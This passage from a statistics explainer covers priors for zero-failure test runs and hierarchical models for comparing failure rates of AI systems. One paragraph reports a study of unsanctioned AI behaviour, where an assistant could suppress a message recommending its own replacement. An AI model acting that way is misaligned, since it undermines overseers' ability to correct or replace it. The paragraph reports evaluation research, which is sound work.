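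The normal prior with s = 2.82 and the uniform prior nearly agree. On the log odds scale, the uniform prior is also a bell-shaped curve centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1.81 and heavier tails than a normal curve. The two priors agree less closely in longer runs. After a million trials with no events, the mode is 1.7 per million under the normal prior and 1.0 per million under the uniform prior.

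### When a prior is weak

A normal prior on the log odds with m = 0 and s = 1 puts 95% of its probability on failure rates between 12% and 88%, and only about one part in 400 billion on rates below 0.1%. Whether this prior is weakly informative therefore depends on the failure rates being estimated.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents a UK AI Security Institute framework for analysing AI evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models, and applies this prior to data that suit it. One example estimates how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers correctly on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The overall log odds of a correct answer have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Further terms let the two domains differ, which brings the prior standard deviation of each domain's log odds to about 1.1. The estimated success rates were 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning,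 or log odds of −0.1 and 1.7, well within the range that the prior favours. Because the data include so many correct and incorrect answers, the prior hardly affects the result.

They argue that an analyst can rarely defend a uniform prior, because people usually know something about how hard a test is. They favour "mildly informative" priors that data can still override. They also recommend a *prior predictive check*, in which the analyst simulates results from the prior before looking at the data and asks whether they are plausible. The second column of the table shows the result of such a check here. Under a prior with s = 1, the probability of a clean run of 1000 is two in a billion, so an analyst who thinks a clean run is quite possible should reject that prior. The check isn't enough to choose among the remaining priors, though. With s = 10, a clean run is quite likely, but about a quarter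 of the prior probability is on failure rates above 99.9%.

### Default priors and their critics

In *A Weakly Informative Default Prior Distribution for Logistic and Other Regression Models*, Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008) wanted a prior that analysts could apply without tuning. They observed that effects in logistic regression are rarely very large. Few inputs change the log odds by 5, which would take a probability from 1% to 50%. For each coefficient they recommended a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) with centre 0 and scale 2.5. They chose this scale partly because the resulting prior has an effect similar to adding half a success and half a failure to the data.

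A single arm has no such coefficient, only the constant term, the baseline log odds. Gelman and colleagues note that a scale of 2.5 for this term would imply a probability between 1% and 99%, which may not make sense for rare conditions. They therefore use a scale of 10, which allows probabilities down to about one in a billion. Applied to 0/1000, this default gives a mode of 0.010%, close to that of the wide normal prior, but a median of about two in a billion. That median is not a finding about an AI system, because 1000 trials cannot support an estimate that low.

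Their evidence does not cover rare events either. They compared priors by how well the resulting models predicted held-out cases in 45 public datasets, where the outcome's share ranged from 13% to 79%. A Cauchy scale of 0.75 did best on average, but they still recommended 2.5 so as to put in less information than they had. The results support mild priors on differences between groups, the default's main use, but they don't show which prior suits a baseline failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

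Boonstra, Barbaro and Sen (2018), in *Default Priors for the Intercept Parameter in Logistic Regressions*, argue that the constant term needs a tighter prior. They point out that a normal prior with s = 10 puts about half its probability on rates below 0.1% or above 99.9%. They instead set the width from the number of trials. They first find the rate at which a clean run would still have a 61% chance, since the data can barely distinguish lower rates from zero. They then choose s so that only 1% of the prior probability falls below that rate or above 100% minus that rate. For 1000 trials, these limits are 0.05% and 99.95%, so s is 2.95, and the posterior mode after a clean run is 0.08%.

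In simulations, their priors generally improved the estimates of the other coefficients when the data were separated or nearly so, and made little difference otherwise. The method was designed to estimate those coefficients. It is awkward for estimating the baseline rate, because planning a longer test widens the prior even though the length of a test is no evidence about how often the system fails. Boonstra and colleagues also discuss an objection by the epidemiologists Greenland and Mansournia that a baseline has no natural centre. Zero is a sensible reference point for the difference between two systems, but 50% usually isn't one for a failure rate. Boonstra and colleagues reply that an analyst can move the centre, and that a very vague prior also makes assumptions.

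Gelman and colleagues themselves raise the objection that default priors hide missing information, since a method that always returns an estimate could give users a false sense of security. They answer that users can still fit the model by maximum likelihood, and that separated data contain information worth using. Both points hold for a zero-event run, but if a report gives only the posterior median, readers cannot tell how much of it came from the prior.

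*Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (Rainey, 2016) shows that the Jeffreys prior, a common automatic choice for separated data, often supplies too much information. This prior can produce smaller estimated effects and narrower intervals than even a highly sceptical prior. Rainey proposes that researchers work out what their prior implies for the quantities they care about before they rely on the posterior.

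Rainey's technical appendix proves that, with separated data, the posterior is proportional to the prior once the coefficient is extreme enough, because the likelihood is practically constant there. A run with no failures behaves the same way at very low log odds. For 0/1000, the likelihood is at least 0.99 at every failure rate below 1 in 100,000, so the run provides almost no information for choosing among those rates.

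After a 0/1000 result, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 is 54% under the normal prior with s = 10, 11% under the Jeffreys prior, 1% under the uniform prior and 0.3% under the normal prior with s = 2.82. A developer who expects millions of uses may care a great deal about this probability, but it depends almost entirely on the prior chosen before the test.

The Jeffreys prior can also make comparisons misleading. *Separation and rare events* shows that Firth's penalty, which is equivalent to this prior in logistic regression, can reverse the direction of a result in large datasets when both the outcome and the explanatory variable are rare, so a group with no events can appear more prone to them. The paper recommends weakly informative priors centred at zero for the coefficients. When comparing two systems, this means putting the prior on the difference in their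 log odds.

### Uniform or informative?

Some statisticians prefer to put the prior on p itself. Beta distributions are convenient because a Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r) after r events in n trials. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) and the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen defended the uniform prior for zero-event data in 2008. When a is below 1, as it is for the Jeffreys prior, the prior density is infinite at p = 0, where the likelihood of a clean run also peaks. The prior then reinforces a conclusion that the data cannot establish, a problem the uniform prior avoids.

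In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback object that neither prior describes what anyone believes, since both put half their probability on rates above 50%. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical scans that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, while the old agent caused them in 15 of every 10,000. They suppose an expert expects the same average risk from the new agent and is 95% sure the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both statements and counts for about as much as data on 28 patients.

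After 0/167, this prior gives a mean risk of 0.022% and a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. Varying the prior's weight from 1 to 5,000 patients while keeping its mean at 0.15% changes the upper limit considerably, but the limit never exceeds 0.4%. If the expert's information is sound, ignoring it leaves out most of what is known about the agent.

They also describe a case where a cautious bound understated a danger. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results in a screening programme. To estimate the chance that she had it, they needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule-of-three bound on that rate gave a 1.8% chance of disease, while an informative prior, based on the test and advice from medical experts, gave 5.3%. The first figure was lower because the bound overstated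 the false-positive rate. They conclude that analysts should report the whole posterior instead of a worst-case number.

One weakness of the contrast-agent prior is that the expert stated only a mean and one upper limit, and the choice of a beta distribution determined the rest. With a = 0.042, half of the prior's probability lies below a risk of about 1.4 in a billion, which the expert never said. A different distribution with the same mean and upper limit could give a much less reassuring posterior.

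### Conservative Bayesian inference

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid such unstated beliefs. The assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, and the method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable answer.

Their main example has two beliefs. The assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal g, and is certain that it is above some tiny physical minimum. They want to know how confident they can be, after n clean trials, that the rate is at or below a bound b, which is higher than g. The worst prior has just two points. It puts probability θ exactly at g, so the system barely meets its goal, and the rest just above b, where a system that violates the claim has its best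 chance of passing. The confidence after the run is therefore at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

An assessor starts out 50% confident that an AI system meets its goal of a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. After seeing no failures in 1,000 trials, the assessor can be at least 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.30%. That minimum would be only 67% with a starting confidence of 10%, and 99.4% with a starting confidence of 90%.

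Zhao and colleagues apply the method to self-driving cars. The claim is that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in the United States in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The goal is a rate a hundred times lower. A standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to support the claim with 95% confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars meet the goal, and 476 million if only 10% confident. Strong prior evidence, such as a simple and well-verified backup system, can therefore shorten the test even under the worst prior.

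The method requires far more evidence once failures occur. To support a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the goal g, however long the run without failures, because the stated beliefs give no reason to favour any rate below g.

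The two-point prior above is the worst for confidence in a bound, but the expected failure rate has a different worst prior. Zhao and colleagues warn that using one in place of the other produces optimistic errors. The assessor still has to justify θ. For a car's backup system, Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similarly verified systems that later proved free of safety faults. An AI developer would need a comparable record for systems and tasks like the one under test.

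## How does the binomial-normal hierarchical model compare two systems?

A prior on the difference between two systems has a natural centre at no difference, unlike a prior on a single system's failure rate. The binomial-normal hierarchical model centres its most important prior, the one on the log odds ratio, at no difference and barely constrains each task's underlying failure rate. Smith, Spiegelhalter and Thomas proposed the model for medical meta-analysis in 1995. Günhan and colleagues added default priors for rare events in a 2018 preprint, published in 2020 as *Random-effects meta-analysis of few studies involving rare events*.

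### The model line by line

In the medical original, the model compares a treatment with a control across several clinical studies, and an event is a side effect or a death. To apply it to AI, replace each study with an evaluation, the control with the old system, the treatment with the new one and the side effect with a harmful output. The model then has three lines. For evaluation i and system j,

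r_ij ~ Binomial(n_ij, p_ij)

log odds of p_ij = μ_i + θ_i × x_j, with x = −0.5 for the old system and +0.5 for the new one

θ_i ~ Normal(θ, τ), where τ is a standard deviation.

The first line treats r_ij, the number of events, as a count from n_ij independent trials with failure rate p_ij. The model uses the counts as they are, so an arm with no events needs no continuity correction.

The second line splits the log odds into a baseline, μ_i, and a difference between the systems, θ_i. Because x is −0.5 or +0.5, μ_i is the midpoint of the two systems' log odds. If μ_i is −6 and θ_i is −2, the old system's log odds are −5 (a failure rate of 0.67%) and the new system's are −7 (a rate of 0.09%). The odds ratio is e^−2, or 0.14.

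The model gives each evaluation its own baseline because tasks differ in how often they provoke failures. Suppose two equally safe systems both fail 10% of the time on a hard task and 0.1% of the time on an easy one. If the old system gets 900 hard trials and 100 easy ones, and the new system gets the reverse, their pooled failure rates are about 9% and 1.1%, so the new system wrongly looks safer. With separate baselines, the model avoids this mistake by comparing the systems only within each task.

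The third line lets the difference between the systems vary from one evaluation to the next. The true log odds ratios have mean θ and standard deviation τ, which is called the heterogeneity. If τ is zero, the new system changes the odds of failure by the same factor in every evaluation. If τ is 0.5, about 95% of evaluations have an odds ratio within a factor of 2.7 of the average.

Günhan and colleagues give each baseline a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, which is meant to be vague. The average difference θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.82, the prior they call weakly informative. They give τ a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal curve centred at zero) with scale 0.5.

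### Where 2.82 comes from

Günhan and colleagues start from the largest odds ratio they would find believable. They assume that θ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and that the odds ratio lies between 1/250 and 250 with 95% probability. A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the standard deviation is

log(250)/1.96 = 5.52/1.96 = 2.82.

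The choice of 250 is a judgement, which they describe as conservative. The prior gives only a 19% chance that the two systems' odds of failure differ by less than a factor of two, and a 41% chance that they differ by more than a factor of ten. Few people comparing successive versions of a system would expect differences that large, so the prior counts as weak.

A second derivation expresses the prior's information as a number of patients. If N patients are split evenly between two groups and half of each group has the event, each cell of the two-by-two table holds N/4 patients, and the variance of the log odds ratio is 16/N. The prior's variance is 2.82², or about 8, so N is about 2. By this measure, the prior adds as much information as two patients in total.

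The 0.5 correction also adds two patients, but it adds them to every study with an arm that had no events, while the prior on θ is applied only once, however many studies there are.

For rare failures, "two patients" understates the prior's weight, because the derivation assumes that half of them have the event. When the failure rate is p and each arm has n trials, the variance of the log odds ratio is about 2/(np). This equals the prior's variance of 8 when each arm has 0.25 expected events, so at a failure rate of 0.1% the prior is worth 250 trials in each arm. That is still little information compared with a few real events, but it can outweigh a short test that finds no failures.

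### The Cochrane check

Günhan and colleagues then compared the prior with 37,773 medical meta-analyses from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. They included every usable meta-analysis with a yes-or-no outcome and more than one study, whether it concerned benefits or harms, and fitted the model to each by maximum likelihood. The middle 95% of the estimated log odds ratios ranged from −1.94 to 2.06 (odds ratios from 0.14 to 7.8).

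The prior's 95% range, from −5.52 to 5.52, is nearly three times as wide, so it covers almost all the treatment effects in the database. This doesn't show that 2.82 is the right standard deviation, since a much narrower prior would also cover most of them.

Bartoš, Otte and colleagues (2023) also used this database, and set narrower priors in *Empirical prior distributions for Bayesian meta-analyses*. They fitted a distribution to the average log odds ratios from almost 12,000 meta-analyses. The best fit was a Student t distribution, which resembles a normal curve with heavier tails, centred at 0 with scale 0.58 and four degrees of freedom. Its 95% range for the odds ratio is 1/5 to 5. The width also depends on the field, and the prior for oral health is up to six times as wide as the one for heart disease.

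Bartoš and colleagues applied a narrow prior to data from a review of honey for children's coughs. In two small studies, 7 of 75 children given honey had side effects such as nervousness or insomnia, compared with none of 79 untreated children. The original review reported an odds ratio of 9.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 76. With a prior fitted to earlier studies of respiratory infections, the estimate fell to 4.3, with an interval from 0.8 to 18. That calculation assumes there is some effect. The evidence for an effect was weak, since the data were only 2.6 times as probable with an effect as without one.

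This example also shows a risk of centring the prior on no difference. The prior shrinks the estimated difference in either direction, which is cautious when the new system looks safer. But when only the new system has failures, it shrinks the apparent deterioration, which a developer checking whether an update has made a system worse may not want.

### The prior on heterogeneity

A half-normal prior on τ with scale 0.5 has a median of 0.34 and 95% of its probability below 0.98. Günhan and colleagues call heterogeneity of 0.25 moderate, 0.5 substantial, 1 large and 2 very large. In the Cochrane data, 95% of the estimates were below 1.05, or below 1.51 excluding the many estimates of exactly zero.

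This prior is more restrictive than the one on θ, because it puts less than 0.01% of its probability on values above 2. Medical researchers can defend it with evidence from thousands of earlier meta-analyses. But *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis* notes that even in medicine, nobody has yet tailored the Cochrane-based priors on heterogeneity to rare diseases, and that the normal distribution of effects across studies may itself be a poor assumption when there are few studies and few events. An update to an AI system could make one kind of failure much rarer and another more common, which would require a large τ. A handful of evaluations cannot reveal such a pattern if most of them have no events.

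### A simplified analysis of A, B and C

Evaluations A, B and C recorded seven events, all from the old system. Set τ to zero for now, so that the odds ratio is the same in all three. Because the arms are equal in size and failures are rare, each event falls in the new system's arm with probability q = e^θ/(1 + e^θ), whatever the baseline. The chance that all seven fall in the old system's arm is therefore approximately

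(1 + e^θ)^−7.

This likelihood depends only on how the events are divided between the arms, so the baselines drop out, and so does C, which has no events to divide. It has no peak of its own, but multiplying by the prior creates one where

7q = −θ/2.82².

At θ = −2.9, q is 0.052 and both sides are about 0.365, so the posterior mode is an odds ratio of 0.055. At that ratio, the new system's odds of failure are about one eighteenth of the old system's. The posterior median is lower, at 0.036, and the 95% interval runs from 0.0008 to 0.39.

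The seven events mainly determine the upper end of that interval, and the prior mainly determines the lower end. To show this, the next table keeps τ at zero and compares the normal prior with two alternatives, the Student t prior of Bartoš and colleagues and the log-F(1,1) prior. *Progression to the mean* (2026) describes the log-F prior as equivalent to adding two artificial observations, one with the event and one without, each with a weight of one half.

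| Prior on the log odds ratio | 95% prior range, odds ratio | Posterior median | 95% posterior interval | Chance that the new system's odds are over ten times lower, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 2.82 | 1/250 to 250 | 0.036 | 0.0008 to 0.39 | 21%, 76% |
| Log-F(1,1) | 1/648 to 648 | 0.032 | 0.00007 to 0.41 | 20%, 76% |
| Student t, scale 0.58 | 1/5 to 5 | 0.30 | 0.015 to 1.1 | 1%, 16% |

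The two wide priors give similar upper limits, but their lower limits differ more than tenfold. The narrow prior gives an interval that includes 1, so the same seven events are no longer clear evidence that the new system is safer. A developer's claim that the new system is probably more than ten times safer therefore depends heavily on the choice between 2.82 and a narrower prior.

### The full model

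The full model also estimates τ and the three baselines. Numerical integration over all of them gives a median log odds ratio of about −3.0. The next table compares this result with the earlier ones and with the result under a very wide normal prior on θ.

| Analysis of A, B and C | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, with limits from the split of events | 0 | 0 to 0.69 |
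| 0.5 correction, inverse-variance weights | 0.23 | 0.035 to 1.5 |
| Normal(0, 2.82) on θ, τ = 0, baselines removed | 0.036 | 0.0008 to 0.39 |
| Full model | 0.05 | 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Full model with Normal(0, 100) on θ | 0.002 | 0.000000005 to 0.24 |

The full model gives a probability of more than 99% that the new system has the lower odds of failure on average, whereas the corrected analysis could not rule out equal safety. But the upper limit of 0.69 from the split of events has a guarantee that holds for any true odds ratio, provided that the ratio is the same in every evaluation. The model's upper limit of 0.5 lacks that guarantee because it also depends on the priors.

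Three evaluations with seven events contain almost no information about τ, so its posterior is practically the same as its prior, with a median of 0.34. Allowing for τ raises the upper limit of the odds ratio because the seven events could partly reflect tasks on which the new system happens to do well. In their software paper *MetaStan*, Günhan, Röver and Friede (2022) mention a scale of 1.0 as an alternative to 0.5 for the prior on τ. That scale raises the upper limit from about 0.5 to about 0.7.

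An interval for a future task's log odds ratio must be even wider than the interval for θ, because θ is the average across the family of tasks and a new task's log odds ratio would vary around it with standard deviation τ. Neither interval applies to tasks outside that family.

### The baseline prior also matters

The rest of the gap between the simplified and full results comes from the baseline priors. μ_i is the midpoint of the two systems' log odds, so a lower failure rate for the new system moves μ_i further below zero, the centre of its prior. The prior therefore mildly favours a smaller difference between the systems. This effect accounts for most of the shift in the median odds ratio from 0.036 to 0.05. It grows with the number of evaluations, because each one adds a baseline with its own prior.

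With a standard deviation of 10, the effect is modest. A uniform prior on the probability scale for each midpoint has a much larger effect, although it seems neutral because it makes every rate between 0 and 1 equally plausible. At low rates, its density on the log odds scale is nearly proportional to the failure rate, so the density falls by a factor of about 2.7 for each unit drop in μ_i. In the example, this prior raises the median odds ratio to about 0.2 and the upper limit to nearly 1, even though the prior on θ is unchanged.

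Bartoš and colleagues also use uniform priors for the baselines. They call the choice inconsequential for testing whether an effect exists, because all the models they compare share the same baseline prior. But when one arm has no events, the baseline prior can change the estimated size of the effect fourfold, so an analyst who reports only the prior on θ omits an assumption the estimate depends on.

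The last row of the table shows the effect of the baseline prior when the prior on θ is too wide to constrain the estimate. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 100 barely distinguishes an odds ratio of 0.01 from one of 10^−9. The baseline prior alone keeps the median at 0.002. With completely flat baseline priors, the median would be below 10^−28, which reflects only the width of the prior on θ.

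### Fitting the model

Analysts usually fit the model with Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics. Stan draws thousands of samples from the posterior by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to guide each move. Hierarchical models can be difficult to sample this way. When τ is near zero, every θ_i must lie very close to θ, and when τ is large, the θ_i can spread out. The posterior is therefore shaped like a funnel, and steps that suit its wide part are too long for its narrow part.

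The usual remedy is a *non-centred parameterisation*. Instead of sampling θ_i directly, the program samples a standard normal variable u_i and computes

θ_i = θ + τ × u_i.

The model is mathematically the same, but the prior on u_i no longer depends on τ. In simulations with a ten-dimensional model, *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Hierarchical Models* (2013) found this form the most efficient when the data were sparse. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), a survey of such methods, recommends it for groups with little data. When each group has plenty of data, the original form is often better. Evaluations with one event or none count as sparse data.

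The 2018 preprint's explanation of this contains two slips. It states that the non-centred form causes problems with sparse data, but then adopts that form for sparse data. It also multiplies u_i by τ² instead of τ. The printed Stan program uses τ, and *MetaStan* gives both the correct formula and the correct reason.

The program also differs from the model equation. The equation splits the variation between evaluations equally between the two systems, so the old system's log odds change by −0.5τu_i and the new system's by +0.5τu_i. The program adds all of τu_i to the new system's log odds and nothing to the old system's. Both versions give a log odds ratio of θ + τu_i and differ only in the baseline, which shifts by half of τu_i. This shift is usually well below 0.5 and the baseline prior has a standard deviation of 10, so the effect on a Bayesian analysis is negligible.

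The distinction matters more for maximum likelihood, which treats each baseline as a fixed unknown number rather than averaging over a prior. Günhan and colleagues report that placing all the variation in one arm makes estimates of τ too low, so they chose the ±0.5 coding.

They released an R package, also called MetaStan, that fits the model without requiring the analyst to write Stan code, but the analyst still has to check the priors. In the package tutorial, *Conducting meta-analysis using MetaStan* (Günhan, 2022), a comment above the example code describes the priors as weakly informative, but the code sets the standard deviation for θ to 100. This is harmless in the tutorial, which analyses 13 vaccine trials with hundreds of events. With A, B and C, the same setting would produce the results in the last row of the table.

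### Hierarchical models in AI evaluation

AI evaluators have begun to use related models, mainly to measure how often systems answer correctly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22 language models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in February 2026 as report AI 800-3. Generalised linear mixed models, which include the binomial-normal model, combine effects that are the same throughout the data with effects that vary between groups, such as questions or tasks.

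Keller and colleagues distinguish accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Accuracy on all similar questions is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only a sample of them. If the mixed model fits the data well, it gives narrower intervals for this broader accuracy than simple averages do. A safety evaluator must likewise choose whether to estimate the failure rate on 500 chosen prompts or on all prompts like them.

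NIST's summary, *New Report*, gives an example of differences that an average doesn't show. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about tables and one about logical fallacies. On the table task, the models answered any one question more consistently than on the fallacy task, but their performance varied more between questions. The summary notes that statistical mixed models are established in other fields but not commonly used by AI evaluators.

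*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), compares four ways of measuring uncertainty. Ordinary confidence intervals and a bootstrap that resamples individual items ignore how the data are grouped, and they gave biased estimates that could suggest differences between models where none existed. A bootstrap that resamples whole groups accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical Bayesian models gave the most stable estimates on an agentic benchmark, which tests systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Their estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the group bootstrap's.

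The comparison supports the hierarchical part of the binomial-normal model. It is weaker evidence for the 2.82 prior, because having few trials is a different problem from having no events.

The UK AI Security Institute has built hierarchical models into its evaluation software, including HiBayES, which the ICML paper uses, and optstop, which stops testing once the estimates are precise enough. According to *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), optstop places a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 on the average log odds of success on a task. When estimated performance falls below 1%, it multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop, so that testing continues long enough to catch rare successes.

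Optstop therefore puts a fairly narrow prior on the quantity for which Günhan and colleagues use a vague one. That suits a benchmark on which a system scores 30% or 80%. Applied to a single run of 1000 trials with no failures, and with all trials treated as alike, the same prior would give a posterior mode of 0.26% for the failure rate, close to the exact upper bound of 0.30%. The binomial-normal model avoids relying on such a prior by estimating how two systems differ instead of how often one fails, though its baseline priors still have some influence.

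Other developers prefer methods without priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a package for small AI evaluations, takes a frequentist approach overall but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence for Bayesian methods.

### Use on zero-event safety data

Medical researchers use the priors of Günhan and colleagues as published. *Second-Generation Aldosterone Synthase Inhibitors for Hypertension*, a meta-analysis of new drugs for high blood pressure, analysed its rare safety outcomes with the MetaStan package, using the normal prior with standard deviation 2.82 and the half-normal prior with scale 0.5.

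No published AI safety evaluation appears to have used this prior on zero-event data. To handle zeros, Benson and colleagues used Firth's penalty in their study of mental health referrals. Williams and colleagues had three earlier counts of unsafe outputs about extremism, all zero, and used the posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior to keep the logarithms of the rates finite. This method estimates each rate separately and puts no prior on the difference between two systems.

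The closest match is *Propensity Inference* (2026), which studies unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions a model takes on its own that humans would disapprove of. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues placed 23 language models in 11 simulated situations, such as one in which an AI assistant could suppress a message recommending its own replacement. They varied 12 features of each situation, including threats to the AI and conflicts between its goals and those of humans, and collected more than 600,000 samples.

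Their analysis resembles the binomial-normal model in several ways. They fitted Bayesian logistic regressions and reported effects as odds ratios, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%. When they pooled results, they gave each pair of model and situation its own baseline but assumed that each feature had the same effect in every pair, which is equivalent to setting τ to zero. They also used what they call an uninformative prior, not one designed for empty arms.

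With 600,000 samples and enough events, the prior matters much less. But Järviniemi and colleagues had to change their tests to get those events, because the first versions typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour. With those versions, most of the comparisons would have been double-zero evaluations. The team recognised that changing the tests could bias the results. If researchers adjust a threatening situation until the model misbehaves, and then remove the threat, the behaviour may become rarer simply because they had selected a version with an unusually high rate. To reduce this bias, the team tested each change on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models.

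## What do single-zero and double-zero evaluations contribute?

A single-zero evaluation can show which system fails less often, but not how much less often. A double-zero evaluation shows almost nothing about the ratio of the two failure rates unless the analyst assumes that different tasks provoke failures at similar rates. Medical statisticians still disagree about whether to make that assumption, so they also disagree about whether to drop double-zero studies.

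### How the events split between the arms

The simplified analysis of A, B and C used only how the events divided between the arms. The exact version of that calculation also works for arms of unequal size. Suppose there are t events in all, from n₀ trials of the old system and n₁ of the new one. If the odds ratio is ρ, the probability that exactly y of the events came from the new system is

choose(n₁, y) × choose(n₀, t − y) × ρ^y, divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible split,

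where choose(n, y) is the number of ways to pick y trials out of n. This is the noncentral hypergeometric distribution, and the baseline does not appear in it.

For evaluation A, with 6/500 against 0/500, the formula gives approximately (1 + ρ)^−6. For B, with 1/300 against 0/300, it gives 1/(1 + ρ). C has no events to divide, so the only possible split has probability 1 whatever the odds ratio. Including C therefore leaves the likelihood unchanged.

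The table gives these probabilities for four odds ratios. The last two columns combine each evaluation separately with the normal prior of standard deviation 2.82 on the log odds ratio.

| Evaluation | Split if ratio is 0.01 | If 0.1 | If 1 | If 10 | Chance that the new system is safer | Median odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 6 against 0 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.0000006 | 99.7% | 0.04 (0.0008 to 0.47) |
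| B, 1 against 0 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 83% | 0.17 (0.002 to 6.4) |
| C, 0 against 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 (0.004 to 250) |

Evaluation A is strong evidence about which system is safer. Its result is 37 times as probable if the odds ratio is 0.1 as if the systems are equally safe. But it is only 1.7 times as probable at 0.01 as at 0.1, and below 0.01 the probability hardly changes. The result therefore gives an upper limit of 0.85 on the odds ratio but no lower limit, so the figure of 0.0008 in the table comes from the prior. The single event in B rules out only odds ratios above 39.

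When the arms are the same size, the evidence about the ratio depends on the number of events in the arm that had them, not on the number of trials. A result of 6/50,000 against 0/50,000 would give the same evidence about the ratio as A. Unequal arms can weaken a single-zero evaluation considerably. If the new system had gone through only 50 trials in A, all six events would fall in the old system's arm 56% of the time even if the two systems were equally safe.

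### Evaluation C alone

The full binomial-normal model gives nearly the same result for C as the split does. The prior's 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1/250 to 250. After 1000 trials in each arm with no harmful outputs, numerical integration gives an interval from about 1/180 to 180, still centred on 1. This slight narrowing comes from the baseline prior. The probability that the odds differ by less than a factor of two rises from 19% to 21%, and the probability that they differ by more than a factor of ten falls from 41% to 38%.

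The estimate for C is centred on 1 because the prior was centred there before the test, so it is not a finding that the systems are equally safe. If one system fails once in 10,000 trials and the other once in 100,000, C still records no failures about 90% of the time, whichever system is safer. If both fail once in 100,000 trials, it records none 98% of the time. Because this result is very likely in all three cases, it does little to distinguish them. A report on C should therefore give the whole interval, since the median alone is just the centre of the prior.

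C does improve what we know about each system separately, since both failure rates now have an upper bound of 0.30%. The new system's failure rate is therefore unlikely to exceed the old one's by more than 0.30 percentage points, which may be all a developer needs to know. With a million trials and no failures in each arm, the bound would fall to 0.0003%, but the interval for the odds ratio would only narrow to about 1/160 to 160.

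### Giving the baselines a shared distribution

Double-zero evaluations regain influence if the analyst assumes that the tasks have similar baseline failure rates. In the extreme case, all three tasks have the same baseline, and the analyst can add up the arms, which gives 7/1800 for the old system and 0/1800 for the new one. C then affects the result only through its arm sizes, and because these are equal, the upper limit on the odds ratio stays at 0.69. If the new system had completed 5000 trials on C's task without a failure, the limit would fall to 0.22. If the old system had done so instead, the limit would rise to 2.2, and the data would no longer rule out equal safety. When each task has its own baseline and the analysis uses only how the failures split between the two systems, the limit is 0.69 in every case.

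A less extreme version draws the baselines from a common distribution and estimates its centre and spread from the data. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Something Out of Nothing?*, used such a model to find out when double-zero studies matter. Their data came from 60 trials that compared the number of strokes after heart bypass surgery with and without a heart-lung machine. In 35 of the trials, no patient had a stroke. The odds ratio was 0.705 whether or not they included those 35 trials, with an interval from about 0.47 to 0.94.

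The researchers then altered the data by doubling the number of patients in the control arms of the 35 double-zero trials, still with no strokes. This moved the odds ratio to 0.756 and its upper limit to 1.006, so the apparent benefit of the newer surgery was no longer statistically significant. The same change had no effect when they left out the 35 trials. Double-zero studies can therefore affect the estimate in this model, but the real ones had arms of nearly equal size and their effects cancelled out.

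Their simulations show the same pattern. When the arms were equal in size, including or excluding the double-zero studies made almost no difference. In another set, 120 of 180 studies had twice as many patients in the control arm as in the treatment arm. When the treatment had no effect, the analysis that dropped double-zero studies detected an effect 10.1% of the time, compared with 4.8% for the analysis that kept them. At a true odds ratio of 1.4, dropping them cut the chance of detecting the effect from 33.5% to 15.2%.

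The errors arise only when the analysis compares rates across studies. Dropping a study that had no events and a larger control arm than treatment arm removes more event-free control patients than treated ones, which makes the control group look riskier than it is. An analysis of how events split between the arms takes each study's total as given, so leaving out studies with no events does not bias it. An analyst who shares information between baselines should therefore keep the double-zero evaluations.

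### What a shared baseline costs

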